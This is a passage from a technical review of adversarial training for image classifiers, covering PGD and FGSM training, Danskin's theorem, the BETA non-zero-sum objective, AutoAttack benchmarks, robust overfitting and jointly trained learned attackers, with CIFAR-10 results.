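The network trained on FGSM examples classifies FGSM images more accurately than clean ones, but misclassifies every PGD example. FGSM uses the true label to compute its perturbations and produces only a narrow range of them, so the network can learn to recognise the perturbations themselves, an effect known as label leaking. At smaller perturbation budgets, the loss is close enough to linear for training against FGSM to be reasonable.

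Robust training also depends on the size of the network. The decision boundary has to stay clear of a whole box around every data point, so it must bend more than a boundary that only separates the points. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small MNIST networks against PGD, the networks predicted the same class for every image, although ordinary training made the same networks accurate. On CIFAR-10, making the network ten times as wide raised robust accuracy from 43.7% to 45.8% and clean accuracy from 79.4% to 87.3%.

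In the MNIST network that resisted changes of up to 0.3, only 3 of the 32 filters in the first layer had any effect. Each of those had a single non-zero weight, so the layer compared every pixel with a threshold. An attacker working within the budget cannot affect the output by changing a dark pixel that is far enough below the threshold. The network's robust accuracy fell sharply soon after the budget passed 0.3. When the researchers built such features in by hand and left out the adversarial training, PGD fooled the resulting networks on every test image.

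The inner problem is not concave, so a gradient attack could get stuck at a poor local maximum. Cevher, in *Challenges in Robust Machine Learning*, quotes a result that for min-max problems of this general kind, even deciding whether an approximate solution exists is NP-hard. To see how bad the local maxima were in practice, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images per dataset. The attacks ended at many widely separated points, but with nearly the same loss and no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find much better maxima than PGD does, so a network trained against PGD would resist all such "first-order" attacks.

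The conjecture has held up fairly well for the perturbation set used in training. The MNIST network still lost a few points of accuracy to extra steps and restarts, so a single run was not enough even though the losses were concentrated. On CIFAR-10, later and more elaborate attacks have lowered the accuracy of PGD-trained networks by a few more percentage points, whereas they brought many of the defences that masked their gradients close to 0%.

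### The linear case

For a linear classifier with two labels, the inner problem has an exact solution, so the training objective can be written without the maximisation. If the labels are +1 and −1, the margin $y\,(w \cdot x)$ is positive when the classifier is right. The cross-entropy is then $\log(1+e^{-\text{margin}})$, which rises whenever the margin falls, so the attacker only has to minimise the margin.

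How far the margin can fall depends on the dual norm of the weights, written $\|w\|_*$: the most that a change of size 1 can move the score. A change of size $\varepsilon$ can move it by $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$, so

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \log\big(1+e^{-y\,w\cdot(x+\delta)}\big) = \log\big(1+e^{-y\,w\cdot x \,+\, \varepsilon\|w\|_*}\big)$$

The ℓ∞ and ℓ1 norms are dual to each other, and the ℓ2 norm is its own dual. For the weights $(2, -1)$, the dual norms are 3, 2 and 2.24 for ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 attackers, the same rates found by hand earlier for this classifier.

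The right-hand side contains no $\delta$ and is convex in $w$, so a standard algorithm can find the best weights. It resembles ordinary regularisation, which adds a penalty on large weights to the loss, but here the penalty is inside the loss and its effect depends on the image. With $\varepsilon = 0.3$ and weights $(2, -1)$, an ℓ∞ attacker reduces every margin by 0.9. This raises the loss from 0.20 to 0.44 for an image with a margin of 1.5, but only from 0.002 to 0.006 for an image with a margin of 6. Robust training therefore penalises large weights mainly through images near the boundary, and the effect fades once all the margins are large.

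Because the problem is well behaved, theorists can describe its solutions in detail. In *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*, Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues exactly characterise linear classifiers trained this way, in the limit where the numbers of data points and dimensions grow in a fixed ratio. No comparable account is available for deep networks, where training relies on an approximate attack and a step along the resulting gradient may not reduce the worst-case loss.

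### Danskin's theorem and the descent step

PGD training updates the weights as if the attacked image were fixed, but the best attack changes as the weights change. The usual justification is a theorem that John Danskin published in the 1960s. Write $\varphi(\theta)$ for the highest loss that the attacker can reach on one image when the weights are $\theta$. Suppose that the perturbation set is closed and bounded and that the loss has a continuous gradient in $\theta$. Then, if the weights move in a direction $h$, the worst-case loss changes at the rate

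$$\varphi'(\theta; h) = \max_{\delta \in S^*(\theta)} h \cdot \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

where $S^*(\theta)$ contains every attack that reaches the maximum. If there is only one such attack, $\varphi$ has an ordinary gradient, and it equals the gradient of the loss at that attack. This is what training needs: for a tiny step, the shift in the best attack can be ignored.

Mądry and colleagues also stated a stronger corollary, that for any best attack, unique or not, a step against its gradient lowers the worst-case loss. In their proof, they take $h$ to be the gradient and show that $\varphi$ rises in that direction. They conclude that $\varphi$ must fall in the opposite direction, which would follow if $\varphi$ were smooth. But a maximum of several functions can have a kink. Cevher gives the simplest case, the maximum of $\theta\delta$ over all $\delta$ between −1 and 1, which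 is $|\theta|$. At $\theta = 0$, every $\delta$ is a best attack, and the function rises in both directions.

The step can raise the worst-case loss even when another step would lower it. Suppose two attacks on an image tie for the highest loss, and the gradients of their losses with respect to two weights are $(1, 1)$ and $(-2, 1)$. A step against the first gradient moves the weights in the direction $(-1, -1)$. This changes the loss under the first attack at the rate −2, but under the second at the rate $(-2)(-1) + (1)(-1) = +1$, so the worst case rises. A step against the second gradient also raises the worst case, because the loss under the first attack rises at the rate +1. The direction $(0, -1)$ lowers both losses.

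*Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample to the corollary and shows that the failure does not depend on the learning rate. The mistake is easy to miss, partly because the same argument is valid when the inner problem is a minimisation. A minimum falls if any of the tied options falls, whereas a maximum falls only if all of them do. *A Tale of Evil Twins* (2019) uses the argument in the minimisation case, for an attacker who can tamper with both the input and the model and wants a low loss on a chosen wrong answer.

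Exact ties between attacks may be rare, but near-ties cause the same problem once a step is large enough to overcome the small difference between two attacks. Near-ties are probably common, since Cevher shows that attacks from different starting points end at clearly separate points with similar losses. Mądry and colleagues had already found this pattern, and it made them confident about the inner problem, but their corollary fails when it occurs.

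Latorre and colleagues propose Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi) as a remedy. It computes several strong attacks on each image and then, as *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains, looks for the weighted average of their gradients with the steepest descent. In the two-attack example, weights of two thirds and one third give $(0, 1)$, and a step against this direction lowers both losses equally. On CIFAR-10, in a setting that met the theorem's conditions, robust accuracy rose faster early in training with DDi than with PGD, and more steadily.

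But Latorre and colleagues report that PGD training still performs better on networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, two standard components that the theory does not cover. They say current theory can't explain this.

Part of the explanation may be that training does not need every step to go downhill. Suppose the two tied attacks have linear losses and training always steps against the gradient of the worse one, with a step size of 0.1. The first step, against the first attack, raises the worst case by 0.1. The second attack is now strictly worse, so the next step works against it and brings the worst case to 0.1 below the start. After a third step the attacks tie again at 0.3 below the start, exactly where three steps in the ideal direction would have led. Optimisation theory generalises this to any loss that is convex in the weights. The gradient at any best attack is then a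 "subgradient", as *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) notes, and steps along subgradients converge if their sizes shrink suitably. The loss of a deep network is not convex, so the result applies to it only by analogy.

A separate problem is that an attack may fall short of the maximum, and *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that its gradient may then be useless for training. In Cevher's example at $\theta = 1$, an attack that stops at $\delta = 0$ gives a gradient of zero, so training makes no progress even though the worst-case loss could fall from 1 to 0. Mądry and colleagues knew that PGD finds only local maxima, but they argued that each one is the true maximum over some smaller perturbation set, so the training step at least reduces the worst-case loss over that set. This is correct if the maximum is unique, but the smaller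 set can be different at every step. The better evidence is that the loss under PGD fell steadily throughout their training runs. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) likewise says that Danskin's theorem does not strictly apply but that training works anyway, at least against the kind of perturbation it uses.

### Whether attacker and defender should share a loss

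Even an exact solution of the inner problem may be the wrong attack, because it maximises cross-entropy, which is only a surrogate for the classification error that the attacker wants to raise and the defender wants to lower. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) argues that this surrogate works for the defender but not for the attacker. Suitably scaled, cross-entropy is an upper bound on the error, which counts as 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The defender can therefore push the error down by minimising cross-entropy, but an attacker who maximises it may leave the error at 0.

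With 1,000 classes, a correct prediction can have a much higher cross-entropy than a wrong one. If the classifier gives every label a probability of about 0.001 and the true label very slightly more, its prediction is correct but its cross-entropy is about 6.9. If it gives the true label a probability just under one half and a single wrong label just over one half, its prediction is wrong but its cross-entropy is only about 0.69. An attacker who can reach both outcomes and maximises cross-entropy will therefore choose the first, which doesn't cause a misclassification.

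Robey and colleagues show that this can happen with a linear classifier and as few as three classes. For an input $(x_1, x_2)$, the classifier's three logits are $-x_2$, $-x_1$ and $x_1$. The input $(0, -1)$ has logits $(1, 0, 0)$, so the classifier correctly predicts the first label. The attacker has an ℓ2 budget of 0.8.

| Attack | Attacked input | Logits | Cross-entropy | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
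| Highest cross-entropy | (0, −0.2) | (0.2, 0, 0) | 0.97 | Correct |
| Largest lead for a wrong label | (0.57, −0.43) | (0.43, −0.57, 0.57) | 0.92 | Wrong |

The attack with the highest loss reduces the true label's lead over both rivals at once, but neither rival overtakes it. The other attack puts half its effort into helping one rival. An adversarial example exists in this case once the budget exceeds 0.71, but an attacker who maximises cross-entropy perfectly will not find one until the budget exceeds 1.

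Their solution gives each player its own objective. The attacker maximises the lead of the best wrong label over the true one, and the defender minimises the cross-entropy on the resulting image:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\, L(\theta, x+\delta^*, y) \quad \text{where} \quad \delta^* \in \arg\max_{\delta \in S}\, \max_{j \neq y}\, \big[f_\theta(x+\delta)_j - f_\theta(x+\delta)_y\big]$$

Here $f_\theta(x)_j$ is the logit of label $j$. This is a bilevel problem, where one optimisation is a constraint on another. It is no longer a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. The attacker's new objective replaces the error without approximation. If the largest lead is positive, the attack has caused an error, and if it is negative, no permitted change can cause one.

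Robey and colleagues derive an algorithm from this called BETA, for "best targeted attack". For each wrong label, it runs a separate PGD-style attack that raises that label's lead over the true one, then keeps the attack that produces the largest lead. With ten steps per attack, BETA takes 90 gradient computations per image on CIFAR-10, compared with 10 for PGD, and would take 9,990 on a problem with 1,000 classes.

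The zero-sum form can be defended in several ways. With two classes, cross-entropy depends only on the wrong label's lead over the true one, so the two attackers have the same goal. With $K$ classes, a correct answer gives the true label a probability of at least $1/K$, so a cross-entropy above $\log K$ always means an error. Robey and colleagues write that the loss can be arbitrarily large while the answer stays correct, but for cross-entropy this requires an arbitrarily large number of classes. With ten classes, only a loss between 0.69 and 2.30 leaves it unclear whether the answer is correct.

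They also claim that the surrogate "voids all guarantees" on the trained classifier's robustness, which goes too far. Every input that has an adversarial example has a worst-case cross-entropy of at least 0.69, so a classifier with a worst-case loss near zero must be robust. The bilevel form gives a tighter bound, because the loss at its chosen attack can't exceed the maximum loss. This difference matters when training can't bring the loss near zero, as has been the case on CIFAR-10. Both forms still need a good inner solver, since the margin by which a wrong label's score exceeds the correct label's is no easier to maximise in a deep network than cross-entropy is.

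Experiments are needed to show how much the choice of objective matters. Mądry and colleagues had already run PGD with the Carlini-Wagner loss, which also compares logits. Their CIFAR-10 network had 46.8% accuracy under 30 steps of this attack, slightly higher than the 45.8% under 20 steps with cross-entropy. BETA did find more errors than PGD on a smaller network that Robey and colleagues trained with PGD. Accuracy was 45.91% under 40 steps of PGD and 43.64% under 10 steps of BETA. Part of that gain may come from trying every wrong label separately, which gives the attack nine attempts instead of one.

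### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Robust accuracies are hard to compare when each paper uses its own test. The common standard is AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced in 2020. It combines four attacks, and an image counts towards robust accuracy only if the classifier labels it correctly under all of them. Two are versions of PGD that adjust the step size automatically. One increases the cross-entropy, and the other, APGD-T, targets one wrong label at a time. FAB searches for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary. Square Attack makes random changes and uses no gradients, which helps to expose gradient masking. RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack.

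Robey and colleagues compared BETA with AutoAttack on nine of the leaderboard's top CIFAR-10 models in 2023, with the usual budget of 8/255 per pixel. BETA was about five times as fast, but its estimates of robust accuracy were 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points higher, so it missed at most 17 adversarial examples in 10,000 images. APGD-T, run for the same 30 steps, matched BETA on one model and found slightly more errors than BETA on the other eight. In practice, people who tested defences had already stopped relying on cross-entropy alone.

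The best of the nine models reached 70.69% robust accuracy. Six years earlier, Mądry and colleagues had reached 45.8% at the same perturbation budget and under a weaker attack. The general form of the objective was still adversarial training, and much of the gain came from more data and larger networks. The leading model was trained partly on images generated by a diffusion model. A narrower network from the same project, with 28 layers instead of 70, reached 67.31%. In another project on the list, the same difference in size changed robust accuracy by 2.7 points in favour of the larger network.

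### Robust overfitting

PGD training is prone to robust overfitting, which Rice, Wong and Kolter described in 2020. Researchers usually cut the learning rate at set points during training. After the first cut, robust accuracy on test images jumps, then declines for as long as training continues, while clean accuracy hardly changes. The usual remedy is early stopping, which means measuring robust accuracy on held-out images during training and keeping the weights with the highest score.

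Robey and colleagues attribute the problem to the surrogate loss and expect BETA to fix it. They trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, on CIFAR-10 with several methods and tested each trained network with five attacks. Robust accuracy in the table is the lowest accuracy across the five attacks. TRADES penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images, and MART gives extra weight to images that the network gets wrong.

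| Training method | Clean accuracy, best version | Robust accuracy, best version | Robust accuracy, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 81.96% | 40.30% | 0.00% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.71% | 43.64% | 39.45% |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 81.64% | 43.34% | 40.97% |
| MART, 10 steps | 78.80% | 44.81% | 41.12% |
| BETA, 5 steps | 87.02% | 41.44% | 41.02% |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.37% | 44.32% | 44.12% |
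| BETA, 20 steps | 82.11% | 45.27% | 45.25% |

The PGD network lost 4.2 points of robust accuracy between its best checkpoint and the end of training, while the 10-step BETA network lost 0.2, which is good evidence that BETA prevents the decline in this setting. With early stopping, BETA's advantage nearly disappears. The 10-step versions of PGD and BETA are then only 0.7 points apart, and each figure has a standard error of about half a point on 10,000 test images. BETA's 1.7-point gain in clean accuracy is clearer, but each training step takes several times as much computation.

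The results are weaker evidence about the cause of robust overfitting. BETA differs from PGD in both its objective and the number of attacks it tries on each image, and either difference could slow overfitting. Testing on two-class problems would separate these explanations, because there maximising the surrogate and maximising the error lead to the same attack. If the surrogate causes robust overfitting, it should not occur in those problems. Robey and colleagues tested only on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes.

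FGSM training fails more drastically. At the end of the run, the network was 94.22% accurate on FGSM examples but 0% accurate under the strongest attack. This is the same label leaking that Mądry and colleagues had seen.

### The cost in clean accuracy

Robust training usually makes a classifier less accurate on unaltered images. In Mądry and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell from 95.2% to 87.3% in the wide network and from 92.7% to 79.4% in the narrow one. The number of attack steps also affects the trade-off between robust and clean accuracy. Going from 5 to 20 steps of BETA raised robust accuracy by 3.8 points and lowered clean accuracy by 4.9.

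The formula for linear classifiers shows one reason why robust training can reduce accuracy. Suppose that each of several hundred noisy pixels is brighter by 0.1 on average when the label is +1 and darker by 0.1 when it is −1. No single pixel predicts the label well, but a classifier that adds them all up can be almost perfect. An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 0.2 can reverse the average signal in every pixel. Each unit of weight on a pixel adds 0.1 to the margin on average but 0.2 to the penalty, so robust training moves the weight to zero and the classifier no longer uses the information in these pixels. If the images contain no stronger signal, no linear classifier can be both accurate and robust.

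This argument shows that a trade-off is unavoidable for some data, but it doesn't show how much of the accuracy loss on real photographs is necessary. Robey and colleagues suspect that the belief in an inherent conflict comes partly from flawed training methods. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) report in *Robust Alignment* that changing the attack budget for training images near the decision boundary has very little effect on robustness. If that holds generally, standard training applies the full budget to these images with almost no gain in robustness, and a smaller budget might recover some clean accuracy.

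## Training the attacker and the classifier together

PGD training computes a separate attack for every image in every batch, uses it for one weight update and discards it. These attacks have a lot in common, since they all raise the same loss of the same classifier. A single network could learn what they share and produce each attack in one or two passes. Baluja and Fischer trained networks of this kind, but only against classifiers that were already trained. Joint training updates both the attacker and the classifier on every batch, so neither falls far behind the other.

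### The alternating algorithm

Let $g_\phi$ be the attacker, a network with weights $\phi$ that outputs a change to the image. One search over $\phi$ replaces the separate search over $\delta$ for each image:

$$\min_\theta \max_\phi \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L\big(\theta,\, x+g_\phi(x,u),\, y\big)\Big] \quad \text{where} \quad u = \nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)$$

The second input, $u$, is the gradient that FGSM uses, and some attackers do without it. Training repeats five steps:

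1. Draw a small batch of training images.
2. Compute $u$ for each image, if the attacker uses it.
3. Run the attacker to get the changes $\delta = g_\phi(x,u)$.
4. Compute the loss on the attacked images and move $\phi$ a small step in the direction that raises it.
5. Move $\theta$ a small step in the direction that lowers it.

*Learning to Defense by Learning to Attack* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) enforces the perturbation budget in the attacker's last layer. A tanh function limits each output to between −1 and 1, and the layer then multiplies it by $\varepsilon$, so every change stays inside the perturbation set.

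Sharing one network between all images has a price. For any fixed classifier,

$$\max_\phi \; \mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta, x+g_\phi(x,u), y)\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

because the attacker on the left has to produce every attack with the same weights. A low training loss may therefore mean only that the attacker is weak.

The procedure resembles training a GAN, but the two networks have different tasks. A GAN's generator starts from random noise, and its opponent, the discriminator, only has to spot the generated images. Here the attacker starts from a real image, and the classifier has to find the true label. People usually train a GAN for its generator, whereas Jiang and colleagues keep the classifier and drop the attacker after training. The classifier then needs no extra component in front of it, unlike systems that clean their inputs.

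### Three attackers

Jiang and colleagues compared three attackers built on the same small convolutional network. The first receives only the image, and the second also receives the gradient $u$. The third applies the second attacker twice with the same weights, recomputing the gradient after the first change. The classifier was a wide residual network with 34 layers, and the budget was 0.031 per pixel, or about 8/255. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10.

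| Attacker used in training | Seconds per epoch | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20 steps of PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 1,311 | 87.30% | 47.04% |
| Image only | 294 | 94.53% | 0.01% |
| Image and gradient | 618 | 85.84% | 51.17% |
| Two gradient steps | 805 | 85.35% | 54.32% |

Of the two attackers that use gradients, one appears to beat PGD training by 4 points in about half the time, and the other, which takes two steps, by 7 points in about three fifths of the time. But Jiang and colleagues took the PGD accuracies from Mądry and colleagues, who trained with seven PGD steps and on their own schedule. The PGD time of 1,311 seconds is probably for ten steps, since ten-step PGD took about as long on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Seven steps would have taken roughly 950 seconds, so the two-step attacker would save only about 15% of the training time.

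The comparison on CIFAR-100 is fairer because Jiang and colleagues trained the PGD baseline themselves. Accuracy under 20 steps of PGD was 23.75% for the baseline, 28.67% for the gradient attacker and 31.03% for the two-step attacker. Under 100 steps, the two-step attacker was still 7.7 points ahead of the baseline, though its clean accuracy was 1.7 points lower. These results support the claim in the published version, *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack*, that the method is more accurate than existing adversarial training and takes less computation. However, they first cut the learning rate at epoch 30 of 100 and do not mention early stopping, so robust overfitting may have left the baseline worse at the end of training than it was earlier.

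The learned networks were also effective as attacks. The two-step attacker, which used two gradients per image, reduced its own classifier's accuracy to 52.71%, almost as low as the 52.12% under 100 steps of PGD. The one-gradient attacker lowered its classifier's accuracy to 49.68%, between the results for 20 steps of PGD (51.17%) and 100 steps (47.72%).

Jiang and colleagues also checked for the warning signs of gradient masking listed by Athalye and colleagues. Trying 100,000 random changes on each test image lowered the accuracy of the classifier trained with the gradient attacker only from 85.84% to 82.67%. More steps and larger perturbation budgets made PGD stronger, and with a large enough budget it always succeeded.

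### Why the image alone is not enough

The classifier trained against the image-only attacker had clean accuracy close to that of an ordinarily trained classifier and almost no robustness, so the attacks it trained on must have been weak. Jiang and colleagues report that training was highly unstable without the gradient.

The best change to an image depends on the classifier's current weights. In the linear example, the attacker should raise the second coordinate when the weights are $(2, -1)$, but lower it if training changes them to $(2, 1)$. An image-only attacker has to store the right directions for every image in $\phi$ and relearn them whenever $\theta$ changes. An attacker that receives the gradient can learn one rule that is right for every linear classifier, which is to move each coordinate in the direction of its gradient. The network can express this rule easily, because $\varepsilon\tanh(cu)$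 is close to FGSM's $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(u)$ when $c$ is large.

The same difference decides whether training settles down. Take the loss $\theta\delta$ from Cevher's example, with $\delta$ between −1 and 1. An exact attacker always gives $\delta$ the sign of $\theta$, and training pushes $\theta$ towards 0. Jiang and colleagues look at what happens when the attacker only takes small steps too. Starting from $\theta = 1$ and $\delta = 0$, the attacker raises $\delta$, which pushes $\theta$ down. By the time $\theta$ reaches 0, $\delta$ is close to 1, so $\theta$ carries on into negative values. The attacker then has to undo all its earlier steps, and the pair $(\theta, \delta)$ circles around $(0,0)$ without ever reaching it. (Strictly, it spirals slowly outwards: a joint step of size $\eta$ multiplies the squared distance from the centre by $1+\eta^2$.)

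If the attacker receives the gradient of the loss with respect to $\delta$, which is $\theta$, it can output $\delta = \tanh(\phi\theta)$. For any positive $\phi$, $\delta$ has the same sign as $\theta$ at every step and pushes $\theta$ back towards 0. The attacker's updates only increase $\phi$, whatever the sign of $\theta$, so later updates never have to undo earlier ones. Deep networks are much more complicated, but this may partly explain why gradients made training stable. Jiang and colleagues also borrowed a method from GAN training that lets the two networks learn at different speeds.

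The image-only attacker can do badly against a fixed classifier, as well as one that changes during training. In *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks* (2018), Xiao, Li and colleagues train an image-only attacker called AdvGAN together with a discriminator that tries to tell attacked images from real ones, which keeps the changes hard to notice. They thought AdvGAN was promising for adversarial training because it beat other attacks on defended classifiers. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) warns that the adversarial training in those tests used only FGSM, so the success might not carry over to better defences.

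In *Robustness-via-Synthesis*, Baytaş and Deb (2021) later trained AdvGAN against several CIFAR-10 classifiers. AdvGAN cut the accuracy of an undefended classifier from 94.42% to 10.89%. It reduced the accuracy of a PGD-trained classifier only from 87.25% to 84.98%, whereas 20 steps of PGD reduced it to 45.91%. Training against an attacker this weak would do little to improve a classifier that is already fairly robust.

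Image-only attackers can sometimes be useful in joint training. Wang and Yu trained a classifier with one in 2019. According to figures collected by Baytaş and Deb, its accuracy was 91.08% on clean images and 44.28% under ten steps of PGD, compared with 47.33% for PGD training on the same attack. But Wang and Yu also penalised the size of the classifier's gradient to stabilise training. This penalty is itself a defence, because a smaller gradient limits how much a small change to the input can raise the loss, so the result does not show how much the attacker contributed.

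FGSM training also uses one gradient per image, and it left Mądry and colleagues' network with 0% accuracy under PGD. The one-gradient attacker avoided this collapse, probably because its rule can change during training. If the classifier learns to recognise the attacker's usual pattern, the loss on that pattern falls, and the update to $\phi$ moves the attacker to a different pattern.

### A learned optimiser with 120 weights

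Jiang and colleagues mainly wanted to do what PGD does with fewer gradients. Xiong and Hsieh (2020), in *Improved Adversarial Training via Learned Optimizer*, keep the usual ten gradients and try to use them better. They first showed on MNIST that PGD could be improved by replacing its fixed step size with a search for a good step size at every step. A PGD-trained network had 87.33% accuracy under PGD and 86.09% under this stronger attack. A network trained with the stronger attack had 88.71% under PGD and 88.00% under the stronger attack. The search was too slow for regular use, so they set out to learn the steps.

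Their attacker treats each pixel separately. At step $t$ it receives the pixel's gradient $u_t$ and updates a memory $h$ of ten numbers:

$$h_{t+1} = \tanh(U u_t + W h_t)$$

A third set of weights, $V$, converts the memory into the pixel's next move. $U$ and $V$ have ten weights each and $W$ has 100, for a total of 120, shared by all pixels. The formula has no constant term, because near a maximum, where the gradient vanishes, one would keep pushing the image away. The attacker's training objective adds up the losses after each of the ten steps, with coefficients from 1 to 10, so it also rewards raising the loss in the early steps.

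Xiong and Hsieh tested each classifier with five attacks and compared the lowest accuracies. On CIFAR-10, replacing PGD with the learned optimiser raised robust accuracy from 40.75% to 42.89% in VGG-16 and from 45.13% to 45.98% in a wide residual network. With the TRADES loss, the wide network's accuracy rose from 52.68% to 54.11%. Accuracy improved every time, but the smallest gain is not much larger than the standard error of half a percentage point on 10,000 test images. An epoch also took 2.2 times as long as with PGD, so the natural comparison would be PGD training with about twice as many steps, which they did not run.

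The optimiser is more impressive as an attack. Ten of its steps reduced the accuracy of the PGD-trained VGG-16 to 41.07%, compared with 42.32% for ten steps of PGD and 40.75% for 100. It had been trained alongside a different classifier, and it also worked on networks trained with TRADES. Baluja and Fischer's image-only attackers, in contrast, mostly failed on classifiers they had not been trained against. The optimiser learns a way of following gradients, which transfers to other classifiers much better than a set of changes that fool one classifier.

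### Other opponents for the classifier

One of the earliest joint designs was the Generative Adversarial Trainer, which Lee, Han and Lee introduced in 2017. Baytaş and Deb describe it as FGSM with a network in place of the sign function, so the generator receives the gradient and outputs the change to the input. An ℓ2 penalty discourages large changes, whereas the tanh layer used by Jiang and colleagues sets a hard limit on their size.

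Other designs use PGD as the attack and learn a different component. In *Rob-GAN*, Liu and Hsieh (2018) noticed that PGD training keeps the loss flat around training images, but that the loss becomes increasingly steep around test images, and concluded that the classifier needs more images. Their generator turns noise into new labelled images, and the discriminator is also the classifier. PGD attacks the real images during joint training, and both real and generated images during final fine-tuning.

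On CIFAR-10, accuracy under a strong PGD attack rose from 29.6% to 36.4%. On a set of 143 ImageNet classes, clean accuracy also rose from 20.05% to 32.4%. A stronger attacker usually lowers clean accuracy, so the benefit probably came from the extra data.

*GanDef* (Liu, Khalil and Khreishah, 2019) trains a discriminator that takes the classifier's logits and predicts whether the image was clean or attacked. The classifier minimises its own loss minus $\gamma$ times the discriminator's loss, and this objective is lower when clean and attacked images produce similar logits. Only the classification loss prevents the classifier from fooling the discriminator while giving wrong answers. For example, if an attack made the classifier mistake every cat for a dog and every dog for a cat, the overall distribution of logits could stay the same.

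In the first version of GanDef, accuracy fluctuated widely during training on MNIST until Liu and colleagues applied the penalty only to attacked images. On CIFAR-10, the classifier had 84.05% accuracy on clean images and 45.62% under a 20-step PGD attack. Training on the same mixture of clean and attacked images without the discriminator gave 83.70% and 43.48%, so the discriminator helped a little. Training on PGD examples alone gave higher accuracy under attack, 48.33%, but lower clean accuracy, 82.06%.

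Baytaş and Deb's own attacker turns a list of 640 random numbers into a change, which they add to a training image. It receives neither the image nor the gradient. They train the attacker to maximise the distance between the classifier's internal features for a batch of clean images and those for the attacked batch. They measure this as an optimal transport distance, the least total movement that would turn one set of features into the other. They train the classifier to minimise cross-entropy on the attacked images plus the same distance.

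Such an attacker cannot solve the inner problem even for a linear classifier with two labels, because it needs to know the image's label. The change that lowers the classifier's score the most reduces the margin for images labelled +1 and increases it by the same amount for images labelled −1. This suggests that most of the robustness comes from the penalty on the classifier, and the paper's experiments support this. Without the penalty, accuracy under 20 steps of PGD fell from 57.50% to 24.55%.

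### Diversity

Baytaş and Deb left the image out of the attacker's input to get more varied attacks. A learned attacker can end up repeating the same pattern, like Baluja and Fischer's network, which drew a faint football on every picture. Jiang and colleagues' attackers are deterministic, so each one produces exactly one attack per image for a given classifier. PGD gets some variety from its random starting points.

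Jang and colleagues addressed this in 2019 with L2L-DA. Its generator receives random noise along with the image and the gradient, and refines its attack over several steps. Training rewards it for producing different attacks from different noise. Xiong and Hsieh retested L2L-DA with the original code and recommended settings. A VGG-16 network trained this way had a lowest accuracy of 34.27% over the five attacks, 6.5 points below PGD training. An epoch took 1,972 seconds, 16 times as long as with PGD, and the generator had about 500,000 weights. The generator's attack on the PGD-trained network was slightly weaker than PGD with the same number of steps.

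The worst-case objective does not reward variety in attacks. If an attacker always finds the worst change, other changes add nothing unless they are as damaging or nearly so. When the attacker falls short of the maximum, variety helps by making it harder for the classifier to learn one pattern and ignore the rest, but it does harm if it leads the attacker away from strong changes. Baytaş and Deb, for example, replaced the tanh layer with clipping because tanh pushed most pixels to the edge of the budget, though the strongest attack on a linear classifier lies at that edge.

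Adversarial Distributional Training, which Dong and colleagues proposed in 2020, learns a distribution of changes around each image. The average loss over a distribution can't exceed the highest loss from a single change, so the attacker's best distribution would put all its weight on that change unless something rewards it for spreading out. Baytaş and Deb report that the method falls short of the best defences but gives more consistent results across attacks.

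Diversity is also hard to measure. Baytaş and Deb generated 100 attacks on each test image and recorded how far each one moved the classifier's internal features. The spread of these distances stayed about the same throughout training, which they take as a sign that the attacks remained diverse. But the spread doesn't measure differences in direction, and attacks that all move the features in the same direction can still move them very different distances.

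The table lists the designs. The networks and tests differ between rows, so only the two accuracies within a row are comparable, and even those sometimes come from different papers.

| Design | Input to the learned network | Its output | Test on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | Accuracy with PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step gradient attacker | Image and gradient | Change to the image | PGD, 20 steps | 54.32% | 47.04% |
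| Wang and Yu's attacker | Image | Change to the image | PGD, 10 steps | 44.28% | 47.33% |
| Recurrent optimiser (VGG-16) | Gradient at one pixel | Next move of that pixel | Strongest of five attacks | 42.89% | 40.75% |
| L2L-DA (VGG-16) | Image, gradient and noise | Change to the image | Strongest of five attacks | 34.27% | 40.75% |
| Rob-GAN | Noise | New image | Strong PGD attack | 36.4% | 29.6% |
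| GanDef | Logits | Guess: clean or attacked | PGD, 20 steps | 45.62% | 48.33% |
| Noise-only attacker | Noise | Change to the image | Carlini-Wagner, 100 steps | 27.54% | 46.54% |

The designs that beat PGD training either give the attacker gradients or keep PGD and add images. L2L-DA shows that even with gradients, a large generator can use them less effectively than PGD does.

### Results that shrink under stronger attacks

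Many of these papers report much higher figures under weaker tests. The next table shows how accuracy on CIFAR-10 changes with the attack. The first and third rows come from Baytaş and Deb, and the others from Jiang and colleagues.

| Training | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 100 steps | Carlini-Wagner, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 87.25% | 45.91% | 45.29% | 46.54% |
| Two-step gradient attacker | 85.35% | 54.32% | 52.12% | 57.07% |
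| Noise-only attacker | 94.17% | 57.50% | 48.62% | 27.54% |
| Interpolation | 90.43% | 75.33% | 67.84% | 61.69% |
| Interpolation with a gradient attacker | 91.65% | 80.87% | 79.20% | 73.46% |

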